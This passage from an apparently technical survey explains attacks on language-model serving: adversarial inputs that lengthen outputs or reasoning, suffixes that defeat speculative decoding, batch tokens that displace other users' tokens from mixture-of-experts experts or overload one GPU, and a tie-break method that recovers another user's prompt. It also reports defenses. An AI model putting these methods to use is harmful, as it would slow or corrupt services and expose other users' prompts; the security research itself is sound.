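where n is the length of the output, pᵢ(end) is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at position i, and oᵢ is the token the model picked there. The first term makes stopping less likely. The second makes the model less attached to its current wording, since a sentence that is heading for a natural end will tend to reach it. NMTSloth uses the gradient to find the input words that matter most, then tries changes to characters, words and sentence structure, and keeps the version that produces the longest output. Later attacks apply the same idea to image captions, speech recognition and vision-language models.

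An attacker can also work without the probabilities. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the finished answer and uses its length as feedback. The attack places small patches on an image, covering at most 5% of its area. An evolutionary search varies the patches' texture and position until the answer becomes long. The attack then makes the patches fainter, checking after each step that the answer stays above a chosen length.

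Xing and colleagues tested four open models with greedy decoding. The next table compares the growth in answer length on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with the largest growth the limit allowed. The ordinary lengths and the last two columns are calculated from the reported averages.

| Model | Ordinary length (tokens) | Length under attack | Limit | Measured factor | Largest possible factor |
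|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 23 | 30 | 512 | 1.3 | 23 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 127 | 185 | 1,024 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 403 | 938 | 1,024 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 244 | 1,022 | 1,024 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

InternVL3's factor is almost exactly the operator's limit divided by the length of an ordinary answer. Halving the limit would have reduced the factor to about 2.1, and a higher limit might have raised it. Qwen3-VL has a lower factor mainly because its ordinary answers are longer, and the attack brought nearly all of them to the limit. The limit hardly mattered for LLaVA and BLIP, so their small factors reflect the models more than the limit. BLIP's factor is uncertain because Xing and colleagues report a 48% increase, but their average lengths imply 32%.

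Processing time rose by 47% on LLaVA, 142% on Qwen3-VL and 293% on InternVL3, roughly in line with the increase in output length. The two models that reached the length limit often did so by repeating text. In InternVL3's answers, the share of four-token sequences that repeated earlier ones rose from 8% to 66%.

ChronoPatch also caused longer delays than Verbose Images, a white-box attack, in seven of eight comparisons. But Xing and colleagues confined both attacks to the same small area of the image, so the results do not show how Verbose Images would perform if it could alter the whole image. For Qwen3-VL models, the average number of requests ChronoPatch's search needed to reach the limit rose from 312 for the version with 2 billion parameters to 1,093 for the one with 32 billion. An attacker can reuse a finished image against the same model without repeating the search.

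With at most 500 queries per service, the attack lengthened answers from three commercial models by 82% (ChatGPT-5), 42% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 38% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Response times rose by factors of 2.3, 1.8 and 2.3, respectively. Response time grew proportionally more than answer length for all three models, so the counted tokens do not fully explain the slowdown.

Penalising repeated words shortened the attacked answers by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3. It also altered 94 of 100 ordinary answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 on InternVL3, because normal writing repeats words too. Blurring, compressing or resizing the image reduced the attack's effect on Qwen3-VL but left answers 45% to 68% longer than usual.

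### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models generate tokens for intermediate steps before they answer, so an attacker can lengthen the reasoning while the final answer stays short. In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) list OverThink, a 2025 attack by Kumar and colleagues, among the attacks that make reasoning much longer, in some cases without degrading the answer. In those cases, a user who reads only the answer may notice nothing but the delay or the bill. Gu and colleagues cite a case in which a single harmless-looking prompt triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Xing and colleagues mention an attack on robots in which writing in the camera's view triggers excessive reasoning.

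### How speculative decoding works

An attacker can also raise the cost of each token without making the answer longer. Speculative decoding is a widely used method for generating several tokens per pass of a large model, and its savings depend on how well a faster drafting method can predict the large model's output. In the basic version, each cycle has four steps:

1. A small model drafts the next g tokens, one after another.
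2. The large model processes all the drafted tokens in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities at every position.
3. The system checks the draft from left to right and keeps the tokens up to the first rejection.
4. The large model supplies the next token. This replaces the rejected one or, if the whole draft passed, extends it.

Suppose the small model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", "and", "has", "many". The large model's predictions match the first two tokens, but its third is "it". The system keeps "Paris and", adds "it" and discards the rest. One pass of the large model has produced three tokens instead of one.

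Under greedy decoding, the system accepts a drafted token if it is also the large model's most probable token. Under sampling, it accepts a token v with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)), where p is the large model's probability and q is the small model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds q, in proportion to p − q. For example, if the only possible tokens are A and B, the large model might give each a probability of 0.5 while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The system accepts a drafted A with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so A appears with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. It always accepts a drafted B and replaces every rejected A with B, so B appears with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The output therefore follows the large model's probabilities exactly, and the acceptance rate, 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, is the overlap between the two models' distributions.

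If the system accepts each token with the same independent probability a, the expected number of tokens per check is

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

The term aⁱ is the probability that the first i drafted tokens all pass, and the 1 is the token from the large model. For g = 4, the result is about 3.4 when a is 0.8 and 1.25 when a is 0.2. The large model therefore runs about 2.7 times as often for the same text when acceptance falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If drafting one token takes a tenth of the time of a large pass, each cycle takes as long as 1.4 large passes. Speculative decoding is then 2.4 times as fast as ordinary decoding when a is 0.8, but only 0.89 times as fast when a is 0.2.

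Early rejections waste the most work. If the four acceptance probabilities are 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, a check yields 1.59 tokens on average, compared with 3.05 if the 0.2 comes last. An attacker therefore has reason to concentrate on the start of each draft.

### Making the large model reject the draft

Speedbump, the attack by Jones and colleagues, adds 20 tokens to the end of a document that the victim's system will process, such as a news article for a summarising service. The attacker finds these tokens by using the gradient to guide repeated replacements, one token at a time, over 12 example prompts, and then uses the same suffix for every document in that task. One version, Speedbump-P, lowers the large model's probability for the drafted tokens, and the other, Speedbump-D, lowers the overlap between the large model's probabilities and the drafter's. Both need the large model's weights,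 and Speedbump-D also needs the drafter's full probabilities.

Jones and colleagues mainly attacked Vicuna-13B, an open language model with published drafters for many methods. The table shows Speedbump-P's effect when Vicuna-13B summarises news articles under greedy decoding. Speed is relative to ordinary decoding, and the quality score, ROUGE-L, measures overlap with a reference summary. SpS is basic speculative decoding, with a separate small model as the drafter. Medusa and Hydra add small prediction units to the large model, the EAGLE methods draft from the large model's internal values, and PLD copies matching passages from the prompt. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern on Vicuna-7B.

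| Drafting method | Tokens per check, before → after | Speed, before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpS | 2.44 → 1.65 | 1.57 → 1.13 | 24.3 → 14.0 |
| Medusa | 2.11 → 1.34 | 1.52 → 1.05 | 24.2 → 8.6 |
| Hydra | 2.88 → 1.69 | 1.92 → 1.23 | 24.2 → 12.1 |
| EAGLE | 3.39 → 1.92 | 2.13 → 1.40 | 24.2 → 10.9 |
| EAGLE-2 | 4.08 → 2.63 | 2.42 → 1.76 | 24.2 → 15.6 |
| EAGLE-3 | 5.68 → 1.77 | 3.40 → 1.42 | 24.2 → 9.7 |
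| PLD | 2.12 → 1.27 | 1.97 → 1.12 | 24.2 → 17.7 |

EAGLE-3 loses the most speed because it gave the largest speedup before the attack. Under attack, its large model runs 3.2 times as often per token, and each token takes about 2.4 times as long. On average, Speedbump-P reduced speed by 37% for summaries, 18% for school mathematics problems and 12% for programming. Several of the attacks worked no better than a random suffix for programming, possibly because code is easier to predict. When the victim used sampling, some attacks made speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding. EAGLE-3's speed on summaries, for example, fell from 2.78 times that of ordinary decoding to 0.96 times.

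The suffix changes the output considerably, as the quality scores show. This is consistent with the guarantee of exact speculative decoding, that the method reproduces what the large model would write for a given prompt, because the suffix changes the prompt. Jones and colleagues tested how much of the slowdown depends on the changed output by penalising changes to the large model's probabilities on the mathematics problems. For most versions of the attack, the strongest penalty restored 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy but removed 66% to 95% of the effect on tokens per check. Most of the slowdown therefore came from making the large model write something the drafter could not predict. The exception was Speedbump-D against SpS, which still reduced tokens per check by 12% to 16% under every penalty. The drafter in SpS is a separate small model that reads the suffix itself, so the attack can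 mislead it while leaving the large model's output largely intact.

The same distinction explains which suffixes work on other systems. Speedbump-P suffixes made for SpS also slowed other drafting methods on the same large model, and on mathematics problems they slowed them more than suffixes made for those methods did. When transferred between Vicuna-13B and Vicuna-7B, they kept only 12% to 43% of their effect. Speedbump-D suffixes made for SpS kept almost all of theirs, because the two systems share a small model. An attacker therefore has to know or guess at least part of the victim's system.

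Jones and colleagues designed their objective around the fact that an early rejection discards more of the draft, but their tests do not clearly support that choice. On mathematics problems with three drafting methods, Speedbump-P lowered the average number of tokens per check from 3.70 to 3.09, while a simpler version that ignored the order of the draft lowered it to 2.97. Both lowered it more than the objective of Mistletoe, a concurrent attack, which reached 3.56 in the same search. This compares only the objectives, because the full Mistletoe attack computes a separate suffix for each input.

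The slowdown from attacking speculative decoding is limited because every check yields at least one token. At worst, the victim loses the whole speed-up and spends extra computation on useless drafts, and can switch speculative decoding off. But the attack still works on an answer that has already reached its length limit, which delaying the stop cannot make longer. In principle, if the two attacks were combined, an answer with twice as many tokens, each taking twice as long, would take four times as long. Jones and colleagues did not test such a combination, and they measured the slowdown per token, so their results do not show how much longer a complete answer took.

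They also processed one request at a time. Batching reduces the benefit of speculative decoding, so an attacker has less to remove, but checking rejected drafts would then use computation that other requests in the batch need.

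## Filling an expert's capacity and overloading its hardware

When a mixture-of-experts model routes too many tokens in a batch to the same expert, some implementations drop the excess tokens, which can change another user's answer. Others process every token, and the whole batch may have to wait for that expert to finish.

### When an expert is full

*The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a 2026 survey, attributes limits on expert capacity to the finite memory of accelerators. Hayes and colleagues give the capacity as

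Bₑ = round(kCBT/n),

where n is the number of experts, k is how many of them each token uses, B is the number of sequences in the batch, and T is the number of tokens in each. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would receive kBT/n of them. The capacity factor C sets how much more than this an expert may accept, so C = 1.6 leaves 60% of headroom. If C is below 1, the layer has to drop some assignments even when the load is perfectly even.

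In the common "vanilla" scheme, the layer fills the experts' places in batch order. It first goes through the batch assigning tokens to their highest-ranked experts, then makes another pass for the second-ranked ones. Suppose each token uses one expert, there are two experts with two places each, and the batch contains two requests of two tokens. If the first expert ranks highest for all four tokens, the earlier request's tokens fill both of its places. The later request's tokens get no expert, even though the second expert is empty.

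Some implementations send the excess tokens to an expert with room, while others drop them. A dropped token stays in the text but skips the full expert. If only one of its two experts is full, it still receives the other's output. If both are full, it passes through the layer unchanged, because a residual connection adds the layer's input to its output.

### Changing the answer to "1+1="

Hayes and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Mixtral-8×7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. The victim's 12-token prompt was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". The model's most likely next token was "2", with a probability of 25.9%, followed by "1" with about 20%. The attacker supplied the other seven 12-token sequences in a batch of eight and always placed the victim's prompt last.

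Hayes and colleagues added a capacity limit to Mixtral that allowed each expert to process at most 38 of the 96 tokens in the batch. This corresponds to C = 1.6, since 2 × 1.6 × 8 × 12 / 8 = 38.4. The limit alone did not change the model's answer.

The attack starts with random tokens. At each step, it changes five tokens in each hostile sequence, keeping a change if it reduces the gap between the score of "2" and that of the highest-scoring alternative. At the start, the second expert processed 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. By step 60, the attacker's tokens had taken all 38 places and the layer dropped the victim's token. This also altered routing in later layers, and "1" became the most likely answer.

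The experiment's starting conditions favored the attacker. The expert was already full, so the attacker had to gain only one more place, and the model's top two answers were only about six percentage points apart. A more confident model might have given the same answer without that expert.

Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack with other capacities. The token counts in the table follow from the formula.

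| Capacity factor C | Places per expert (of 96 tokens) | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | Yes |
| 1.6 | 38 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 48 | No |
| 2.4 | 58 | No |
| 3.2 | 77 | No |
| 4.0 | 96 | No |

Only the last setting makes the attack impossible. The attacker had 84 tokens, enough to fill any of the smaller buffers if they had all gone to the same expert. The failures at 48, 58 and 77 places therefore reflect the limits of a 1,000-step random search, and a better search might succeed.

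The attack failed when the victim came first in the batch. That position protects only a token's first choice of expert, because the layer assigns all first choices before any second choices. If the attacker's tokens fill an expert with their first choices, a victim at the front can still lose that expert as a second choice.

The same hostile sequences also affected prompts the attacker had not designed them for. On two other sums, the probability of the correct answer fell by 1.5% and 1.8%, and the model's answer to the second changed from right to wrong. Two prompts are too few to establish how often this happens.

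In another version, which Hayes and colleagues call denial of expert, the attacker tries to keep the victim's tokens out of a chosen expert, regardless of the effect on the model's answer. The third expert in the first MoE layer had a capacity of 20 tokens and initially processed six of the victim's 12 tokens. The attack displaced all six within 28 steps. This version requires white-box access because the search counts how many of the victim's tokens reach the expert.

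Removing the capacity limit stops the attack. Hayes and colleagues also tried three measures that keep the limit: shuffling the batch, raising C, and sampling experts according to the router's weights instead of always taking the top k. Their random search failed against each measure, but they don't claim that any of them guarantees protection. For sensitive requests, they suggest running the model twice with different batch orders and investigating any substantial difference between the answers, which doubles the computation.

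### How far the result carries

The attack is a proof of concept in a toy setting. It requires a modified Mixtral and an attacker who controls the rest of the batch. Hayes and colleagues expect a limit of 38 tokens to harm ordinary answers on longer texts. They did not test instruction-tuned models, which services are more likely to deploy.

Controlling nearly the whole batch is not necessary in principle. Suppose a fraction h of the batch's tokens are hostile and all choose one expert, while ordinary tokens spread evenly. The expert overflows once h + (1 − h)·k/n exceeds C·k/n, which means

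h > (C − 1)(k/n) / (1 − k/n).

For Mixtral with C = 1.6, hostile tokens must make up 20% of the batch to fill an expert. For a model that uses 8 of 256 experts with the same C, they need only about 2%, because each expert has a much smaller share of the places. Losing one of eight experts may matter less to a token than losing one of two, however. Both figures assume that the attacker can direct every hostile token to the same expert and that these tokens come early enough in the batch.

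### Displacement and rounding

An answer can also change with the batch when no expert is full, or when the model has no experts. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Serving software may group sums differently for different batch sizes, and if two possible next tokens are nearly tied, the rounding difference can change which one is chosen.

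*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured this effect on three small models without experts. It compared their answers to the same harmful requests and ordinary test questions under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring found changes in 0.51% of the safety results and 0.14% of the others. A manual check of 63 candidate changes confirmed only 17, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Kadadekar then reran 55 cases that had changed. Of these, 22 changed again with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, and none changed with a setting that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch.

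Batch-invariant arithmetic would not prevent displacement. A full expert drops the token however precisely the computer adds, because the capacity rule is part of the function the layer computes. Displacement also changes the result more than rounding error does, since it removes an expert's entire contribution to the token. An evaluator can distinguish displacement from rounding error by repeating the test with batch-invariant arithmetic and recording which experts process the victim's tokens.

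If the routing margin is very small, a rounding difference may be enough to make the router select another expert, even in a model with unlimited expert capacity. An attacker has little control over such a switch, whereas Hayes and colleagues could search for the tokens that occupied a particular place.

### Do current models drop tokens?

The available evidence on open models suggests that experts usually have no capacity limit. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular serving programs, process all the tokens that an expert receives, even if this takes longer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a library for training large models that also processes every token by default, which is called "dropless" routing. The library offers capacity limits as an option, to make memory use predictable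 early in training, when the router is still poor. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that dropless routing improves model performance, which gives designers a reason to prefer it apart from security.

This evidence concerns open software, and two of the three sources concern training. Displacement may still be possible in commercial services, because a provider with its own serving program could set a capacity limit.

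Designers instead try to prevent overload during training. A common form of the penalty for uneven routing is

n·Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average routing probability it receives. With eight experts and an even spread, the penalty is 1. If one expert receives everything, it is 8. Too strong a penalty harms the model, because it pushes tokens away from the experts that suit them.

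The Chinese AI company DeepSeek relies mainly on a different method in its V3 model. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the model adds a bias to each expert's score before top-k selection. During training, the bias rises by a small step if the expert received fewer tokens than average and falls if it received more. A weak additional penalty discourages extreme imbalance within a single sequence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the bias and the penalty, but its first few MoE layers choose experts by applying a fixed hash function to the token's identity. In those layers, a small change in internal values cannot switch the route. However, every copy of a token goes to the same experts, and anyone who knows the function can predict which ones.

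These methods balance the load across experts during training, and an operator normally serves the model with its router fixed. *A Replicate-and-Quantize Strategy for Plug-and-Play Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) points out that the balance often fails to carry over to serving, because the inputs and batches differ from those in training. An attacker can look for inputs that differ in the most harmful way.

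### Why one device can delay the others

Large MoE models often need several accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Under expert parallelism, each device holds some of the experts. At each MoE layer, the system sends each token to the devices that hold its chosen experts and then collects the results. The next step cannot begin until the last device finishes, so the busiest device determines how long the layer takes.

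Suppose eight devices share 8,000 token assignments. With an even spread, each handles 1,000. If 3,200 go to one device, the other seven average about 686 each, but the layer takes 3.2 times as long if time is proportional to the number of tokens. If all 8,000 go to one device, the layer takes eight times as long while seven devices stand idle. The total expert computation is the same in all three cases, so a limit on the number of tokens or experts would not detect an attack that concentrates tokens this way.

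The number of experts each token must use can lower this maximum. For D devices with E_d experts each, Huang and colleagues give the largest possible load on one device, relative to an even spread, as

D·min(k, E_d)/k.

When Mixtral runs on eight devices, each device holds one expert and each token goes to two experts. If every token chooses the same pair, two devices split the work equally, so each carries 8 × 1/2 = 4 times the load it would have under even routing. This is the maximum for Mixtral in this setup. If each device held 16 experts and each token went to eight (k = 8), one device could hold all eight chosen experts, and the maximum would be 8 times the even load.

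The experts account for only part of the running time. If they normally take a share s of the time and the attack makes them m times slower, the total time grows by a factor of

1 − s + s·m.

Huang and colleagues found that the experts typically take more than 60% of a layer's time. The two maxima of 4 and 8 become total factors of 2.8 and 5.2 if s = 0.6, and 1.9 and 3.1 if s = 0.3. Gu and colleagues note more generally that the damage to a system depends on how much of its critical path the attacked stage occupies and how much slack the system has.

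An attacker can slow a whole batch by controlling only some of its tokens. If a tenth of the tokens go to one of eight devices and the rest spread evenly across all eight, that device has 0.9 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 times its usual load. The expert layers then take up to 1.7 times as long for everyone in the batch, including users with ordinary prompts.

### Repeating one token

In the attack that Huang and colleagues call RepetitionCurse, the attacker sends a prompt that repeats a single token thousands of times. The copies produce similar internal values, so the router sends nearly all of them to the same experts. The attack requires no search and no access to the model. The concentration was about the same for prompts of 100 to 16,000 tokens and for five different system prompts (the instructions a provider places before the user's text).

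The attack targets prefill, the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt at once before generating its answer. A long prompt therefore sends many tokens to the same layer at the same time. The user experiences the delay as a longer time to first token.

The two headline figures for the attack were measured on different systems. A preprint dated January 2026 reports that the attack made Mixtral 3.063 times slower on a commercial service accessed over the internet. The abstract of the later conference version reports a 20% to 148% rise in time to first token across models that the researchers ran themselves on eight GPUs. The later version gives a factor of 2.48 for Mixtral, 1.91 for Llama-4-Scout and 1.22 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

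The local figures are better evidence about routing, because a commercial service's delay also depends on its hardware and other traffic. Mixtral's average time to first token through the service rose nearly fivefold, from 5.3 to 25.8 seconds. The figure of 3.063 is the lower end of a confidence interval. For Kimi-Linear, the corresponding figure was 4.7, although the expert computation slowed by only 7% on the researchers' own eight GPUs. Huang and colleagues infer that the provider spreads the experts over more devices. Queues or other differences in how the service handles the two kinds of prompt could also contribute.

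The January version also timed the expert computation separately, using prompts of 20,000 tokens. The table gives the slowdown on two, four and eight GPUs. The last column is calculated from the formula for the largest possible load.

| Model | Experts per layer (used per token) | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs | Largest possible load on 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | 8 (2) | 1.49 | 1.82 | 2.65 | 4 |
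| Llama-4-Scout | 16 (1) | 1.59 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 (8) | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.49 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 (6) | 1.14 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 128 (4) | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 8 |
| Kimi-Linear | 256 (8) | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 8 |

More devices make the attack stronger, but its effect on most models is far below the maximum. The attacker does not control which GPU holds each expert. If the eight experts that a repeated token selects in Qwen3 are on eight different GPUs, the load remains even, although the other 120 experts are unused. Mixtral on eight GPUs lacks this protection, since any fixed pair of experts leaves six GPUs idle.

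Expert placement doesn't fully explain the slowdowns. Llama-4-Scout sends each token to one routed expert, so if all tokens went to the same one, a single GPU would receive eight times its usual share. The model's expert computation slowed only twofold, so either some tokens still went to other experts or computation time grew more slowly than the number of tokens.

An experiment by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger the Straggler*, also suggests that token counts overstate delay. They altered Mixtral's router so that a secret trigger would send 94.5% of assignments to experts on one of four GPUs, which is 3.78 times an even share. The 99th-percentile time to first token rose by only 43%, and the system processed 14% less text per second. Even the overloaded GPU was busy only about half the time. Much of the time probably went to something other than expert computation, such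 as communication between the GPUs.

Whether such delays matter depends on the service's deadline. Huang and colleagues model a service that normally meets its deadline for 99% of requests and assume that every request becomes 2.48 times slower. If ordinary delays vary as much as prompt lengths do in one record of real traffic, 86.4% of requests would still meet the deadline. With a second record, where lengths vary more, 96.2% would still meet it, because the deadline already allows for some very long prompts.

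### Rearranging the experts

Operators already move experts between devices to even out the load. *CRAFT* (2026) describes two methods. Placement puts a busy expert on the same device as lightly used ones, and replication copies a busy expert so that several devices can share its tokens. Experts can have unequal loads as long as the total load on each device is similar.

Huang and colleagues tested EPLB, DeepSeek's tool for rearranging experts according to recent traffic, first on traffic with only ordinary requests and then on traffic that also included the attack. They compared it with a placement designed against the attack. This placement is based on how many different tokens would overload each expert if repeated, and it puts the experts with the most such tokens on separate devices.

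The next table converts their simulated results into the busiest device's load as a multiple of its load under an even spread. The last column gives the lowest load any placement could achieve if every token chose the same k experts and each expert had one copy. Those experts can occupy at most k of the D devices, so the load cannot fall below D/k.

| Model | Devices | EPLB, ordinary traffic | EPLB, after seeing the attack | Placement against the attack | Lowest possible |
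|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

EPLB helps little because the experts that attract repeated tokens may not be busy in ordinary traffic. Placing experts to counter the attack comes close to the limit in every case, but the limit rises with the number of devices. Llama-4-Scout gains nothing because a single expert can receive all the tokens, and moving that expert only moves the overload to another device. Copying the expert would let two devices share its tokens, but each copy takes memory.

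The operator has to copy the experts that the attack overloads, but the attacker can change the repeated token. In Qwen3's middle layers, most repeated tokens go to the same few experts, so copying those could block many versions of the attack. Huang and colleagues suspect that these experts act as a fallback for text that fits no familiar pattern. In the first three layers and the last layer, the overloaded experts vary with the token, so the operator has no small group to copy.

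Another difficulty is that EPLB rearranges experts only every few minutes. *FreeBalance* (2026) instead predicts the load and starts rebalancing before the tokens reach a layer, without changing their routes or the model's output. It reduced the ratio of the highest to the average device load by up to 32.8%, and prefill time by 13.1%. Its predictions may be less accurate for unusual input, so these gains may not carry over to an attack.

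A filter could also reject repetitive prompts. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well. At about 8,000 tokens, average perplexity was 9.4 for natural text, 3.8 for code and 1.21 for the attack. They consider a filter impractical because it could also reject legitimate code and would require running another model on every prompt. However, the average for code is still well above the attack's, and counting distinct tokens would catch a prompt that repeats only one. An attacker could then mix several tokens that use the same experts, which neither check would detect as easily.

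### Bringing the capacity limit back

A capacity limit would also bound the delay. He, Cai and colleagues propose one for inference in *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025), so that busy experts drop their excess tokens instead of holding up the rest. If expert i receives Nᵢ tokens and the average is N̄, the share of assignments dropped is

Σᵢ max(Nᵢ − γN̄, 0) / Σᵢ Nᵢ,

where γ is the capacity factor. Suppose four experts on separate devices receive 50, 30, 15 and 5 tokens. The average is 25, so γ = 1.2 gives each expert 30 places. The first drops 20 tokens, a fifth of the total, and the busiest device's work falls by 40%. On the version of Mixtral trained to follow instructions, dropping 12% of the overloaded tokens made inference 85% faster.

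With this limit, a prompt that repeats one token could no longer give an expert more than γ times the average load. But it could still fill the expert's capacity, and under first-come assignment the tokens dropped as a result may belong to other users. The operator would then have replaced a delay with a possible wrong answer. Dropping excess tokens only from the request that overloads the expert would avoid harming other users, but the system would have to track which request each token belongs to.

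## Reading another user's prompt through a shared batch

An attacker who competes with another user for places in an expert can also learn what that user wrote, because the victim's tokens can affect whether the attacker's token gets a place. Yona and colleagues used this to recover secret words letter by letter. Their attack works on models with expert-choice routing, in which each expert selects its tokens from the whole batch.

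### Expert-choice routing

Zhou and colleagues proposed this design in 2022 in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*. In the models described so far, which use token-choice routing, each token goes to its k highest-scoring experts. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead takes the K tokens that score highest for it. Yona and colleagues set K much like the capacity limit in token-choice models:

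K = B·L·γ/N,

where L is the length of the longest of the B sequences, N the number of experts and γ the average number of experts per token. With 32 sequences of 40 tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert processes exactly 160 tokens.

Suppose an expert can process two tokens per batch, and the four tokens in a batch score 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 for it. The expert processes the first and third tokens. Now suppose the third token belongs to another user, who replaces it with one that scores 0.5. The expert then processes the second token instead of the third, so the second token's route has changed even though its own text and score have not.

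The experts always have equal loads, so designers do not need a training penalty for uneven routing. But *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) notes that several experts often select the same token while other tokens get no expert.

Expert choice suits language models poorly because they write one token at a time. During training, an expert ranks each token against later ones, which do not exist yet when the model generates text. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that in a model with nine MoE layers, each using two of 16 experts per token, the selections could carry more than 50 bits of information per token about future text. In its experiments, the training loss fell abnormally low when experts ranked tokens within chunks of 512, and shuffling the tokens removed this effect. Designers have therefore used expert choice mainly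 where the whole input is available from the start. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions vision transformers and the encoder of T5, a text model whose decoder kept token choice. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text together.

### The tie-break attack

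The attacker wants to find the next token of the victim's prompt and already knows the tokens before it, or is starting with the first. The attacker guesses a token, chooses an expert, and builds a batch from four parts:

1. The victim's prompt contains the unknown token.
2. A probe sequence contains the known beginning of the prompt, followed by the guess.
3. Blocking sequences contain tokens that score highly for the chosen expert, and fill all but one of the places ahead of the unknown token.
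4. A long padding sequence raises L, and therefore K, so that the experts do not drop the victim's tokens by default.

The guess and the unknown token now compete for the expert's last place. The attacker submits the batch twice, once with the probe before the victim's prompt and once with it after. The table shows what happens to the guess in each of the six possible cases. Yona and colleagues label these outcomes "Target token", but their explanation and the logic of the attack concern the guess.

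| Score of the guess, compared with the unknown token | Probe before the victim's prompt | Probe after the victim's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Kept | Kept |
| Lower | Dropped | Dropped |
| Equal | Kept | Dropped |

Suppose the victim's prompt is "cat" and the attacker already knows "ca". For the chosen expert, "r" after "ca" scores 0.91 and "t" scores 0.88. If the attacker guesses "r", the guess has the higher score, so it gets the expert's last available place whether the probe comes before or after the victim's prompt in the batch. If the attacker guesses "t", the guess and the victim's token are identical and follow identical text, so they reach the first MoE layer with the same internal values and get the same score. The sorting program breaks the tie by position in the batch, so the guess gets the place only when the probe comes first. A wrong guess normally has a different score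 from the victim's token, so the order doesn't affect which of them gets the place.

The attacker also has to guess the unknown token's rank for the expert, because other tokens in the victim's prompt may take some of the expert's places. For a prompt of M tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the attacker tries up to V guesses at each of M ranks for each of the M tokens, so the number of queries grows as O(VM²).

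The victim's service does not report which experts it used, so the attacker has to infer the route from the probe's output scores. In a model with several MoE layers, attention mixes the effect of one dropped token with the effects of others. Yona and colleagues therefore use a local copy of the model to calculate the output for each possible route, and find the route whose output matches the observed scores. A token in a model with D layers of N experts has 2^(DN) possible routes, or 65,536 for two layers of eight. They consider only the 2,517 routes that differ from an estimated one in at most four of the 16 choices. For all 32 layers of Mixtral, the full number would be 2^256.

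An attacker who has a complete candidate for the prompt needs only two queries to test it. The probe contains the whole candidate, and the attacker looks for a tie at the last token because that token's internal values depend on all the text before it. This could confirm, for example, that a user submitted a standard letter containing a particular name.

### What the experiment showed

Yona and colleagues tested the attack on the first two layers of Mixtral-8×7B. They replaced Mixtral's token-choice router with an expert-choice router and kept the original weights. The secrets were the 1,000 most common English words, split into single letters. The attacker chose guesses from the 26 lowercase letters and the space. The victim supplied one of the 32 sequences in the batch, and the attacker supplied the rest.

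They also rounded the router's probabilities to five decimal places, because tiny arithmetic differences could otherwise separate two scores that should be equal. Rounding can also make different tokens tie, but this hardly affected the results.

The attack recovered 996 of the 1,000 words and 4,833 of their 4,838 letters. This required trying all eight experts of the first MoE layer and six padding-sequence lengths, and took up to about 100 queries per letter on average. The longest word had 11 letters, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the attack would perform on prompts of ordinary length. With Mixtral's full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a prompt of 100 tokens, trying every guess at every rank would take up to 2 × 32,000 × 100² = 640 million queries.

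A better search might need far fewer queries. Yona and colleagues suggest using a language model to propose likely tokens first. They also suspect that an attacker could learn from guesses that don't produce a tie, because each one reveals whether the unknown token scores higher or lower than the guess. They have not tested either idea.

### The assumptions in a real service

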